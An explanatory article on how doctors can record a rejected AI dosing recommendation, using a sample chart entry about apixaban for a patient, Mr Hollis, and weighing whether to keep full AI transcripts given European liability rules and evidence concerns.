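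National law still governs doctors' own liability. In Romania, for instance, a patient has to prove fault, harm and a causal link between them, according to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A European patient may therefore find it easier to win against the company that made a model than against the doctor who relied on it.

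### Recording a rejected recommendation

A doctor who rejects AI advice can do more about her own records than about any of these laws. Mr Hollis's note already has a line on the dose, but a fuller entry would also help someone who had never met him to follow the decision:

> **12 November 2026, 10:40.** The patient has atrial fibrillation and a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2. Before using AI, I planned to prescribe apixaban 5 mg twice daily. I asked [tool and version] for a drug and dose, entering "nearly 80", 72 kg and creatinine 1.6. It advised apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily because of his age and kidney function. I did not follow this advice because he is 79 and weighed 72 kg today, so he meets only one of the label's three conditions for the lower dose (creatinine) and would need two. We discussed his risks of stroke and bleeding with and without treatment. He most wants to avoid a stroke that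 would stop him living at home, and he chose treatment. I told him about the AI advice and why I disagreed. He will have a blood count today, stop ibuprofen and turmeric by Friday, and start apixaban 5 mg twice daily on Monday if the count is satisfactory. I will repeat his creatinine in four weeks and review the dose before his 80th birthday.

The entry includes the doctor's own mistake, the words "nearly 80", because it probably explains the model's mistake. The entry also gives a reason that anyone can check against the label, whereas a later reader would learn almost nothing from "clinical judgement". She should write the entry on the day, because if she adds a reason after hearing about a stroke, the record system will show the time and the jury may think she made it up.

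Few doctors could write a full entry about every AI suggestion. A full entry makes sense when the advice concerns a serious risk and the doctor does something different. If she ignores a suggestion to ask about a patient's diet, she doesn't need to record it.

### Whether to keep the AI's answer in the chart

The entry summarises what the model advised, but a clinic also has to decide whether to keep the complete question and answer. The main reason to keep them is that nobody can reliably recreate them. The company may have replaced the model by the time a lawsuit begins, and even the same model might give a different dose when asked again. Without the originals, a doctor who followed reasonable-looking advice would have no proof of what she saw. The clinic also needs them if it wants to read a sample each month.

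A saved AI answer can become evidence against the doctor who received it. In the brain-bleed experiment, many more participants sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had rejected an AI finding. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images, so a lawyer can see what the software marked. A doctor who knows that every answer will stay on file may also stop asking the AI when she is unsure, which is when she most needs a second opinion.

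Leaving the AI's answer out of the chart may not protect the doctor, because the software company may have a copy that a court could order it to hand over. An answer found that way looks worse than one the doctor recorded and explained. Deleting the answer after a patient has complained could be worse still, because courts can penalise people who destroy evidence.

Full transcripts also make a record harder to use. A colleague who needs Mr Hollis's dose in a hurry shouldn't have to read three pages of advice to find it. Transcripts can spread errors too, because a model that reads the rejected answer in his notes in the spring may recommend 2.5 mg again.

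A clinic can avoid most of these problems by putting the short entry in the chart and storing the full exchange separately, with the model's version and the date, for as long as it keeps other medical records. It should adopt this rule before anything goes wrong and apply it to every consultation, including those where the doctor and the model agreed. Mr Hollis's next doctor would see 5 mg in the notes, with the reason beside it, and would need to open the model's answer only to find out where the 2.5 mg figure had come from.
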